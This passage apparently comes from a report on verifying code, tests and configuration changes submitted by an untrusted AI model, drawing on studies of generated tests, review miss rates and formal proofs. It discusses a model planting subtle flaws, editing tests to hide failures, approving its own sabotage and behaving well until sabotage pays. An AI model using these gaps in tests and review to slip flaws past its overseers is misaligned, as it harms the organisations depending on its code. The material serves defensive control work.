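The incomplete test misses this fault but would catch a function that never asks for approval. The vacuous test compares the function with itself, so it passes whatever answer the function gives. Telling these two tests apart requires more than one faulty version of the function. A test that fails on both the correct and the faulty version, such as one that expects approval for $200, is wrong.

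When a model submits a test, the organisation usually has only one version of the code and doesn't know whether it is faulty. If the code is faulty, the good test fails and the other three pass, so a rule that accepts only passing tests would reject the one test that could have exposed the fault.

### Tests that cannot fail

Vacuous tests are easy to write by accident. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a test that compared a generated table with a handwritten one. After the project deleted the handwritten table, the test compared the generator with itself, and 49 assertions kept passing without checking anything. The project replaced them with handwritten expected values.

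*Bounded Loops* (2026) calls a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing. The project found 47 such checks in its catalogue and 14 more in its test suite. Reviewers had missed them because each assertion was true. Before the fixes, Philipp's gates also accepted all seven planted vacuous tests.

A better way to find weak tests is to break the code on purpose and see whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this with an email-processing program, replacing the whole body of a function with `return 0`. All three assertions in GPT-5.4's test still passed because the test used already-processed messages, for which the function should return 0 and change nothing. The reference test failed because it used unread messages, which a working function marks as read.

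A test that something does *not* happen needs particular care. *Doc2Harness* (2026) discusses a test that a tool refuses to read files outside its workspace, which also passes if the tool can't read any files. The benchmark therefore adds positive controls, such as a permitted read that has to succeed, and counts the original test as failed if its control fails. In the invoice test, the positive control is the check that the first submission is paid. Without it, a program that refused every invoice would pass.

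### How often generated tests enforce a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when a model writes tests for faulty code. They generated 60,780 small faults in and around the functions changed by 145 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) from three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect.

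Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines. Nobody reviewed the tests.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

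An ordinary test generator would have discarded every test that failed on the faulty code, including every test that revealed the fault. Of the tests it would have kept, between 11% and 29% required the faulty behavior, and the rest didn't detect it. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test expected that error.

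Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of faults and fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects. Depending on the project, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others left the study because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

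The 8% to 17% figure covers only tests written for faulty code, so the share among all generated tests would be lower. The researchers also put each fault back into every later version, which leaves out the chance that a user would have reported the fault. The faults were artificial, and some were obvious. Haiku is also a small model, and a stronger one might notice more faults, or it might more reliably follow the instruction to produce a passing test.

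Real bugs can produce fault-enforcing tests too. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library function that should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match. A bug made it return false when two different types of object held the same text, "abc". A model wrote a test expecting true when given the correct code, but expecting false when given the buggy code.

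When someone fixes such a bug, the test fails, and a developer has to work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong. If they trust the test, they may undo the fix.

### What the usual filters miss

Tools that generate tests often apply a series of automatic filters. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes three: a test must build, pass every time in repeated runs, and add coverage by running code that no earlier test ran. Some tools also use mutation testing, which counts how many mutants (deliberately changed versions of the code) the tests detect.

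| Filter | What it removes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | Tests that don't compile | A test that only asserts that true is true |
| Passes repeatedly | Flaky tests, whose results vary between runs | Vacuous and fault-enforcing tests |
| Adds coverage | Tests that run nothing new | Tests that run new code without checking the result |
| Kills mutants | Tests that don't notice changes in the code | Fault-enforcing tests |

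The first filter's gap is a practical problem. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,320 generated tests, of which 1,073 were placeholders that asserted only that true is true. All of these placeholders came from one tool.

The second filter in Meta's tool discards failing tests, including useful ones, because the tool can't distinguish a test that has found a bug from one that expects the wrong result. A person with the specification can often tell which it is. In the study of the three Python libraries, 11% to 14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code had found the fault. At an assumed two minutes per test, and the $47 an hour that GDPval's figures imply, reading enough failures to find one fault would cost roughly $11 to $14. It would cost more on ordinary code, where fewer failures come from real faults.

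Test coverage shows only that a line ran. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) forces each decision in a program to go the other way and counts an outcome as checked only if a test fails because of the change.

### Mutation testing by hand

The approval function is small enough to show how mutation testing works. The original code uses the correct condition, *amount* ≥ 1000, and each row of the table is one mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

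| Mutant | Expects true for $5,000 | Expects false for $200 | Expects true for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *amount* > 1000 | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| *amount* < 1000 | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Always false | Killed | Survives | Killed |
| Always true | Survives | Killed | Survives |

The first two tests run all of the code and produce both possible answers, so their coverage is complete. Together they kill three of the four mutants, a mutation score of 75%. The surviving mutant shows that the $1,000 test is missing, and adding it raises the score to 100%.

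Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If amounts are in whole dollars, *amount* > 999 gives the same answers as *amount* ≥ 1000, so no test can kill that mutant. The total must exclude such mutants, but no general procedure can identify them all.

Now suppose the code is the faulty version, *amount* > 1000, and one of its mutants is the correct version, *amount* ≥ 1000. The tests for $5,000 and $200 don't kill that mutant, so they again score 75%. The fault-enforcing test, which expects false for $1,000, kills it and raises the score to 100%. Mutation testing treats the current code as correct, so a test that preserves a fault can raise the score.

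Running a new test on the code from before the patch has a similar weakness. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) counts a test as successful only if it fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and the best agents did this on 77.5% of test-writing tasks. The rule removes vacuous tests, because they pass on both versions. But a fault-enforcing test can also fail on the old code if the patch introduced the fault. In the study of the Python libraries, the test failed on the old code in 99.8% of the fault-enforcing cases that the researchers could compare, so the rule would have removed almost none of them.

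### Whether high scores predict bug detection

Zhao and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how many real bugs a set of tests finds. They had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a corrected version. When the models saw the correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage (the share of the code's decision outcomes that the tests run) tended to detect more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and the mutation score correlated with bug detection equally well. That comparison had only 13 data points, one for each model setting.

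Within a single model's tests, the correlations were weak, and those for coverage were mostly below 0.2. This result matters more to an organisation that has already chosen its model and wants to know whether to trust a particular set of tests. When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was almost no help in predicting detection. Mutation testing couldn't be used, because it requires every test to pass first, which excludes any test that exposes the existing bug.

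Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had models write both code and tests, then selected sets of tests that reached the highest available coverage or mutation score. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and detects the fault if its oracle also rejects the faulty result. The selected sets triggered about a third of 6,066 faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

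The miss rate of 98% or more applies only to hard faults, because Hamidi and colleagues deliberately removed the easy ones, which made up more than half of those they collected. They also used short Python exercises and mostly small models. For an untrusted author, though, the hard faults are the relevant ones. The results also suggest that a reviewer with limited time should look at the oracles before asking for more inputs.

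### Where generated tests have gaps

An author who knew which cases the tests usually skip could put a flaw in the code that handles them. Shi and colleagues looked for such gaps in tests that four models had written for 895 complex Java functions. They first checked which inputs the tests covered, then changed the code to see which changes made the tests fail.

| What a test should cover | Share covered or detected |
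|---|---|
| True and false inputs | Over 93% |
| Empty text or lists | 38.8% |
| Missing (null) values | 34.8% |
| Negative numbers | 23.8% |
| Fallback cases, used when no listed case applies | 31.2% |
| Code that handles errors | 10.0% |
| Wrong contents in a returned object | 32.5% |

The last figure comes from only 163 cases, all in code that the tests reached. The models' tests were also weak on negative and empty inputs in a separate set of simple functions, so complexity doesn't explain the whole pattern. The models mostly tested normal use. *SWE Atlas* similarly reports that agents check what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

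PIT, a standard mutation tool, overstated how much of the error-handling code the tests checked. Its figure was 44.5%, against 10% in the stricter analysis by Shi and colleagues, partly because PIT produced mutants for less than half of that code. Shi and colleagues also didn't count code as checked when a mutant only crashed the test, since a crash doesn't show that any oracle checked the result.

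An organisation can use these gaps to decide where to plant faults. In the invoice program, it could plant them in the code that handles a negative amount, a missing supplier, an empty invoice number, or a database that fails halfway through a payment. If the model's tests catch none of these faults, a high overall score is weak evidence that the tests are good.

### Taking the oracle from the specification

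*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, sorts oracles by the source of their expected result, which may be a specification, the existing code, an earlier version, or a person. All 17 methods that took the expected result from the code used no outside specification, so they had no independent way to detect errors in the code.

Models write tests that catch more faults when they can't see the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. The models then wrote tests either in a fresh session with only the task description or in the conversation that already contained the faulty code. The tests from the fresh sessions caught 25% of the faults, and the others caught about 14%.

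Both sets of tests ran over 95% of the lines on average, so the difference didn't come from running more code. When the models could see the code, adding the task description made no significant difference, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem either. The models seem to have relied mostly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't remove the gap. Tests written from the description still did better than tests written from the code when Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions vague.

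At a detection rate of 25%, three in four faults still went undetected. Hamidi and colleagues gave models the description along with an input known to trigger the fault, and asked only for the oracle. In sets chosen by mutation score, the best result rose from 1% to 28.6%, but most gains were much smaller. Sets chosen by coverage didn't improve at all. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only the assertions had changed, which is puzzling because detection depends on them.

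Tests written from a specification can also reject good code. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of four coding agents built faithful checks for more than 63% of 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications. About 12% of their tests failed on the reference program, and the suites detected fewer than 60% of the mutants (versions of the program with deliberately introduced bugs).

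So someone still has to read the oracles. This is much easier than reviewing the code, because the reader can compare one expected value with one sentence of the specification. For the approval function, they only need to compare "$1,000, true" with "$1,000 or more". At the same assumed two minutes per test, this costs about $1.60. Reading the oracles works best when the expected values are plain numbers or words. If the test calculates them with the program's own code, the reader has to review that code too.

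Withholding the code from a model that writes tests guards against honest mistakes, but an untrusted model can still write a bad oracle on purpose without seeing the code. If the same model wrote both the code and the tests, it could make them agree.

### Running a test from an untrusted author

A test can do harm before anyone accepts it, because checking it means running it, possibly under an account with access to passwords or other secrets. If the test copies a password to another machine, rejecting the test afterwards doesn't undo the leak.

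Reading the test may not be enough, because its setup can load other files. The Python tool pytest, for example, automatically loads files named conftest.py from the test folders, so a harmless-looking test can come with a harmful setup file. The reviewer should treat such files as part of the test.

It is safer to run new tests in a fresh container with no network connection, no real credentials and a made-up ledger, and delete the container afterwards. If a test needs a live payment service, the organisation can replace the service with an imitation that returns fixed answers.

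### Adding, editing and deleting tests

A new test leaves the existing ones in place. A vacuous test gives false confidence but removes no protection. A test that enforces a fault may block a later fix, but it will then fail visibly and someone can investigate. But editing or deleting a test can remove the only one that would have caught a certain fault, and no failure will reveal the loss.

Often only one test in a suite protects against a given bug. In *TestSuiteBench*, 73% of the mutants failed exactly one of the original tests. Each mutant targeted a single requirement, so the share may be lower for ordinary bugs, but many requirements in the benchmark's applications evidently had only one test covering them.

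Changing an old test also requires knowing what it checks and why that should change, whereas adding a test is largely self-contained, as Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. After adjusting for project and size, pull requests involving a coding agent had 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds of adding tests, but about a quarter lower odds of modifying them. They also cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed.

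When a patch breaks an existing test, the patch's author has a reason to edit the test, because either correcting the patch or changing the test makes the failure disappear. In *TensorBench* (2026), between 16% and 37% of the patches from five recent agents broke at least one existing test.

Flagging every change to a test file would produce too many warnings. Dhuri's agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. So Dhuri screened only for assertions removed from existing files, new markers that make the test tool skip a test, and work that passed its own version of the tests but failed the original ones.

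The last of these is the most useful because it doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious edit. The organisation keeps its own copy of the old tests and runs them on the new code. If they all pass, it can consider the new tests separately. If one fails, a person decides from the specification whether the code is wrong or the requirement has changed. For example, when the company raises its approval limit from $1,000 to $5,000, the test that requires approval at $1,000 has to change, and someone who knows about the new policy should approve the edit.

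## Checking patches

A patch that passes every test can still do harm wherever the changed code runs. For example, the invoice patch looks up the invoice number before each payment. Its reviewer has to establish that it stops every duplicate payment, still pays every valid invoice, sends no money to the wrong account, and doesn't change how approvals and refunds work. A hostile author only has to make one of these false in a single case.

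The length of a patch is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. If a three-line patch changes a function that other code calls from 40 places, the reviewer should look at all 40. At an assumed three minutes each, that takes two hours. GDPval's figures imply a rate of $47 an hour, so the check costs about $94, which is more than the $50 allowed in the running example.

An organisation can save money by running the automatic checks first, so that people read only the patches that survive them.

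| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the diff (the list of changed lines) | Edits to files that the task didn't need | Harm done by the permitted lines |
| Existing tests | Failures in the cases they cover | Every other case |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Some kinds of error, such as reading past the end of a list | Code that runs cleanly and does the wrong thing |
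| Human or AI review | Nothing with certainty | Any flaw the reviewer overlooks or doesn't understand |

### The automatic checks

Before the work starts, the company can decide that the invoice task may change only the payment module. A program then rejects any patch that touches the approval rules, the build scripts or the list of outside packages. This check takes seconds, and it reliably catches changes to those files as long as the model can't alter the program. But the payment module can already move money, so one bad line in it can do the full million dollars of harm.

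When a patch replaces an image, a compressed archive or compiled code, the diff shows only that the file changed. The simplest policy is to refuse such files unless the task calls for them, and to rebuild any generated file from its source.

The organisation then runs its own copy of the existing tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. Tests written before anyone discovered the duplicate payments probably don't include a pair like "0042" and "42".

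Static analysis tools come in two sorts. Many search for suspicious patterns, such as text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. They are fast but can miss some of the errors they look for. Sound analysers consider every possible input and can prove that a program never makes a certain kind of error, such as dividing by zero. They also raise false alarms, and the author has to rewrite good code until the tool can verify it. Neither sort would flag a patch that treats "0042" and "42" as different invoices, because comparing two pieces of text is legal. Somebody would first have to tell the tool that the two are the same invoice, which amounts to writing a specification.

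### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Its automatic grader counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the grader. The maintainers could accept each patch or request changes, and they didn't know whether a human or a model had written it.

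Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. Poor quality mostly makes the code more expensive to maintain. The other two problems are the ones that matter for harm, and patches with both had passed the tests. The grader seldom failed a valid patch. When maintainers reviewed patches it had failed for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue.

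The study probably overstates the problem for current models. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had to judge the patches without running their own tests.

Newer models still fall well short on a harder benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain. The previous version graded patches with tests the agent couldn't see and a list of criteria from the maintainers, covering correctness, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 2.0 keeps most of this method. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted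 score.

When Cognition launched the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the scores from Anthropic's comparison two weeks later: 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A patch can earn part of the score, so these are not merge rates. The tasks are also harder than ordinary maintenance, so an organisation shouldn't expect half of its routine patches to be bad.

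Cognition put particular weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful engineer would infer without being told. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a similar part. In the invoice program, a patch might stop duplicates in the nightly payment run, and pass a test of that run, but still allow them on the screen where staff pay invoices by hand.

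A model can rank first on tests and last on design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two solve rates for each of the four models it lists. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but the lowest rate, 15.9%, when solutions also had to meet the benchmark's standards of design and taste. Fable 5 solved 46.5% of the tasks by the basic measure and 29.1% by the stricter one. An organisation that chose between these two models on test results alone would pick GPT-5.5, and its reviewers would send work back more often than if it had picked Fable 5.

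Grading a patch thoroughly takes far more effort than producing one. The FrontierCode developers spent over 40 hours on each task, which would cost about $1,880 at $47 an hour. According to Franzen, each attempt at a task by Fable 5.2 on its High setting cost an average of $6.72. Cognition can reuse each task to grade every new model, but a company that receives a patch for its own program has to check something new each time.

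### What reviewers miss

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. If a company's reviewers also rejected about a third of good patches, and each rejected patch were lost, the result with the 0.1% check would fall from +$435 to about +$277. In practice, a rejection usually leads to another round of changes, which costs less than losing the patch.

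Their decisions can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss deliberate flaws, since nobody had planted any. Cognition found some evidence that flaws survive review, though it doesn't give a rate. Its staff and AI agents audited the patches that maintainers had originally merged, which had passed both tests and human review, and often found subtle edge cases. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged version. In one project, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

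Even the best AI reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 had a measured miss rate of 67%. At that rate, the company in the running example loses $6,255 per patch. If several reviewers each missed 67% independently, the company would need twelve of them to bring the combined miss rate below 1%. Reviewers built on similar models are unlikely to be independent, so it would probably need more than twelve.

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

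A vendor of review tools benefits from such findings, and the respondents were describing their own habits from memory. But some of the answers don't flatter the industry or its tools:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging | 82% |
| Pull requests have grown in size | 67% |
| Reviewers understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail | 58% |
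| Very confident of understanding AI-written changes as well as human ones | 26% |
| The organisation tracks defects that reach production | 22% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects reach | 18% |

Requiring a human to approve every patch gives less protection than it seems to. The reviewer may understand a patch's purpose without having followed each line, and the purpose of a subtly bad patch looks fine. Few of these organisations could learn from experience how often their reviewers miss defects, because they don't count the ones that get through.

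An agent that reviews its own patch can catch accidental mistakes. Its approval is no evidence that the patch is free of deliberate flaws, because an agent that inserts a flaw on purpose will also approve it. A different model is a better reviewer, though it can miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the patch.

Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the relevant area should review changes to payments, authorisation rules and database structure, whoever wrote the code. This is sensible because it bases review on the possible harm. CodeRabbit's own engineers ship most low-risk changes without human review. The company counts the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review can't skip review again until their record improves.

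A good track record is less useful for judging an untrusted model, because the model can behave well until a patch is worth sabotaging. People have done this too. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the usual program for remote login.

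Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the bad releases had mainly reached test versions of Linux, so the damage was small, but the backdoor could have reached a vast number of servers within a few more months. Ordinary code review would have been a weak defence, because the contributor had the authority to approve changes and part of the backdoor was in files that reviewers don't normally read.

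The case also shows that a patch's apparent importance can be misleading. A compression tool has no obvious connection with remote login, so someone estimating *H* from the tool's purpose alone would have put it far too low. *H* depends on which other programs load the code and what those programs are allowed to do.

### Asking for patches that are easier to read

Before the model writes anything, the organisation can reduce the work of review by limiting what it will accept. Gill says of today's larger pull requests, "Nobody can read all of that line by line". With a size limit, the organisation can automatically refuse such patches and ask for the work in parts.

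Keeping patches small doesn't guarantee that they can be checked reliably. The human patches behind SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines on average in METR's sample, yet maintainers disagreed with earlier decisions on about a third of them. Several small patches can also be harmless separately and harmful together, so someone should read the combined diff before release. But a reviewer who finds a 17-line patch confusing can reasonably reject it for that reason alone, which is Christiano's answer to Wentworth applied to a single patch.

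New dependencies deserve a stricter rule. A dependency is an outside package that the program loads. Adding one may take a single line in a diff but bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the company has read. That package can load others, and its next version can differ from the one the company examined. If the invoice patch only needs to strip leading zeros from a number, the model can write those few lines itself. When a package is necessary, a person can choose it, specify the exact version and review it separately from the patch.

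Separating reorganisation from changes in behaviour also helps. Suppose the model rearranges 400 lines of the payment module and adds a 12-line check for duplicates. If it submits both in one patch, the reviewer has to read 412 lines, which costs about $161 at the earlier assumed speed of two lines a minute. If it submits the rearrangement separately and a program can confirm that this doesn't change the module's behaviour, the reviewer reads 12 lines for under $5, plus the cost of reading any surrounding code they need to understand them.

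### Checking that a refactoring changes nothing

A refactoring is a patch that reorganises code without changing what it does. It is unusually easy to specify, because the old program already defines the right answer for every input. Translation validation, a technique from work on compilers, can be used to check the new program against the old one. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is hard, but a separate program can compare each translation with its source and reject any that behaves differently.

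For the function that decides whether a payment needs approval, the old code tests whether *amount* ≥ 1000. The validator asks a solver for an amount at which old and new code give different answers:

old(*amount*) ≠ new(*amount*)

If the solver finds an amount on which the two versions differ, the patch isn't a refactoring, and anyone can confirm this by running both versions on that amount. If no such amount exists, the versions agree on every input, and the solver can produce a certificate like the one worked through earlier.

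| New code | How the program stores amounts | A difference the solver would find |
|---|---|---|
| not (*amount* < 1000) | Whole dollars | None |
| *amount* > 999 | Whole dollars | None |
| *amount* > 999 | Dollars and cents | $999.50 |
| *amount* ≥ 1000 and *amount* ≠ 48,217 | Whole dollars | $48,217 |

The last row is a deliberate flaw that exempts a single amount from approval. If amounts run up to a million dollars, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of missing it. The solver can find the flaw directly because the exempt amount appears in the formula.

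Translation validation works best on short pieces of code without complicated loops. On other code, the validator sometimes fails to reach an answer. The organisation should then treat the patch as unproved and either review it by hand or ask for a simpler one. The patch's author can also supply hints about how a loop in the old version corresponds to a loop in the new one. The validator has to check these hints, as it would those in a certificate.

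The comparison covers only the effects that the validator models. If it compares only return values, it won't detect that the new version also writes to a file or takes ten times as long. A validator for the payment module would need to model every payment, ledger entry and network message. An equivalent refactoring also keeps the old code's bugs, so one of the faulty duplicate check would still pay invoices twice. The organisation needs a different kind of proof for a patch that is supposed to fix something.

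### Code that carries its own proof

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee described a way for a computer to run code without trusting its author. Their example was the packet filter, a small function that picks out the network packets an application needs. It runs fastest inside the operating system's kernel, but a bad filter there could overwrite the kernel's memory. The usual protections, such as checking every memory access while the filter runs, slow it down.

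In proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy, for example that a packet filter may access only the packet and a small working area. The filter's author sends the machine code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the filter at full speed. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

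This suits an untrusted model well, but it guarantees only what the policy covers. A filter could stay out of forbidden memory and still discard every packet the application needed. Proving the invoice program memory-safe would rule out some ways of causing harm, but the model could still make it pay the wrong supplier.

For a long time, few people had the resources to write such proofs for substantial programs. Philipp notes that dedicated teams spent years on verified cryptography such as HACL*, parts of which now run in Firefox and the Linux kernel. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, AI agents wrote 75,900 lines of security software and the annotations needed to verify it, while a human supervisor gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

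The agents worked in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. Its tool, GNATprove, turns a program into proof obligations, which are small statements that must hold for the program to be correct. If a line reads entry *i* of a table with 100 entries numbered from 1, GNATprove must prove that 1 ≤ *i* ≤ 100 whenever the program reaches that line. It passes most obligations to automatic solvers. The agents wrote proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle for the few that the solvers couldn't handle.

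GNATprove established all 49,280 obligations in the collection, including 5,039 for one component that a human had written:

| Part of the collection | What the proofs establish | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Correct results for some basic algorithms, no run-time errors in the rest | 34,820 |
| Lookup table written by a human | Correct results | 5,039 |
| Secure connections and chat client | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
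| Certificate authority | Correct reading of input formats, no run-time errors in the parts that handle signatures | 2,696 |
| Private-network software | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
| Remote login | No run-time errors | 1,190 |

Run-time errors here are faults such as arithmetic overflow and reading outside a table. Ruling them out for every input is valuable, since many security holes begin with one. But most of the agents' software has no proof that it computes the right thing. The total number of obligations is also not a good measure of how much somebody has proved, because the depth of proof varies widely. The lookup table has about 2.8 obligations per line and the remote-login code about 0.3.

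#### Whether the cost has really fallen

Philipp estimates that agents reduced the human effort needed for such work by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate is based on work on FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including extra review and the time spent preparing instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

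Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative, and it can't support much more than that. An experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks, and the comparison doesn't cover a proof that the results are correct. Across three modules, including FrodoKEM, supervision took about 16 hours and the use of the models cost €150. At $47 an hour, the supervision would cost about $750, or $250 per module. Even if the true saving were only fivefold, proofs would become affordable for many programs where nobody would have considered them before.

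The saving grows when later patches touch code that already has a proof. If the specification stays frozen, the organisation can rerun the prover on each new version, and nobody has to read the code to check that the proved properties still hold. A full run on Philipp's collection takes hours. At the invented price of $5 per machine-hour, five hours would cost $25, half the price of the $50 review in the running example.

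#### What got past the proofs

Two defects in the collection show what an organisation still has to check by other means. In FrodoKEM, an agent wrote a routine that packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every obligation held, and the smallest version passed the official test vectors, which are inputs published with their correct outputs. Only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

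In the remote-login software, an agent swapped two fields in the formula that produces encryption keys. GNATprove accepted the code because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening exchange with another program, OpenSSH, appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet was wrong. Testing two copies of the agent's software against each other might have missed the error, since both would have made the same swap.

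Timing is another gap. Code can return the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker who measures the difference may learn the key. Philipp used separate tools to measure timing, but these provide evidence only about the runs measured.

The proofs are also about the source code, but the computer runs the machine code that the compiler produces from it. Necula and Lee's scheme avoids this problem by attaching the proof to the machine code. Users of Philipp's collection still have to trust the compiler, the random-number source and the code that handles network connections.

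For the invoice patch, a few hundred past invoices whose correct payments an accountant has confirmed would serve as the test vectors, and the bank's own test system would take the place of OpenSSH. Both check the program against something the model didn't write, so they can reveal a misunderstanding shared by the model's code, specification and proof.

Philipp suggests reviving N-version programming, in which separate authors write the same program from one description and a computer compares the results. Because patches are cheap, the company could ask two different models for the duplicate check, run both versions on the same invoices in a sandbox, and have a person examine only the cases where they disagree. This would catch a sum that one model secretly exempted from approval, provided the test invoices included that sum. It would miss mistakes that both models made in the same way,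 for example because the description never mentions leading zeros.

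## Checking configuration changes

A configuration change alters what a program does without touching its code. Anyone can read "approval limit for Acme: $5,000" in a few seconds, but to judge it they need to know things the diff doesn't show. These include whether other suppliers inherit Acme's settings, whether another rule overrides the limit, which other programs read it, and what a blank field would do. Some systems treat a blank limit as zero and others as no limit.

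Configuration changes often skip the tests that code has to pass. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the security company tested each new version of its software and released it in stages, but relied mainly on an automatic validator for individual content updates, which it classed as configuration data.

A new setting can also take effect everywhere at once. Cloudflare, whose network sits between a large share of websites and their visitors, released software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of customers. But a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds, according to *Code Orange* (2025).

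### An access rule that grants too much

Suppose a company lets an outside accountancy firm read a document if it is an invoice and its supplier is on a list called "Audit 2026". The audit ends, and someone asks the untrusted model to remove the firm's access. The model deletes the condition about the supplier, which lets the firm read every invoice.

Deleting the line that names the finished audit widens the rule, because that line is a condition and each condition narrows the rule. The diff is still about what a reviewer would expect, since it contains only that one deletion.

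| Version of the rule | Who supplied the invoices it covers | Invoices the firm can read (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Suppliers on the list | 300 |
| After the model's change | Any supplier | 20,000 |
| What the company wanted | No rule at all | 0 |

The new rule is valid and nothing crashes. The firm's staff may never notice that they can see 19,700 more invoices. If the company searched its settings for "Audit 2026" to confirm that the firm's access was gone, it would find nothing. Trying to open one of the 300 audited invoices from the firm's account would expose the mistake.

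Cloudflare made almost exactly this mistake by accident. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes an automated change meant to stop a router in Miami from announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá. The change, which Herdes and Strickx write "looks innocent at a glance", removed the list of Bogotá addresses from nine rules. In some of those rules, the only remaining condition was that a route be "internal", which matched every route that Cloudflare shares across its own network. The router announced all of those routes to outside networks, which sent traffic meant for other companies to Miami. An operator reversed the change after 25 minutes.

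A rule can also start to grant more access without anyone editing it. If somebody adds every supplier to the "Audit 2026" list, the original rule exposes all 20,000 invoices. Changes to lists and groups therefore need the same checks as changes to the rules that use them.

### Three large outages

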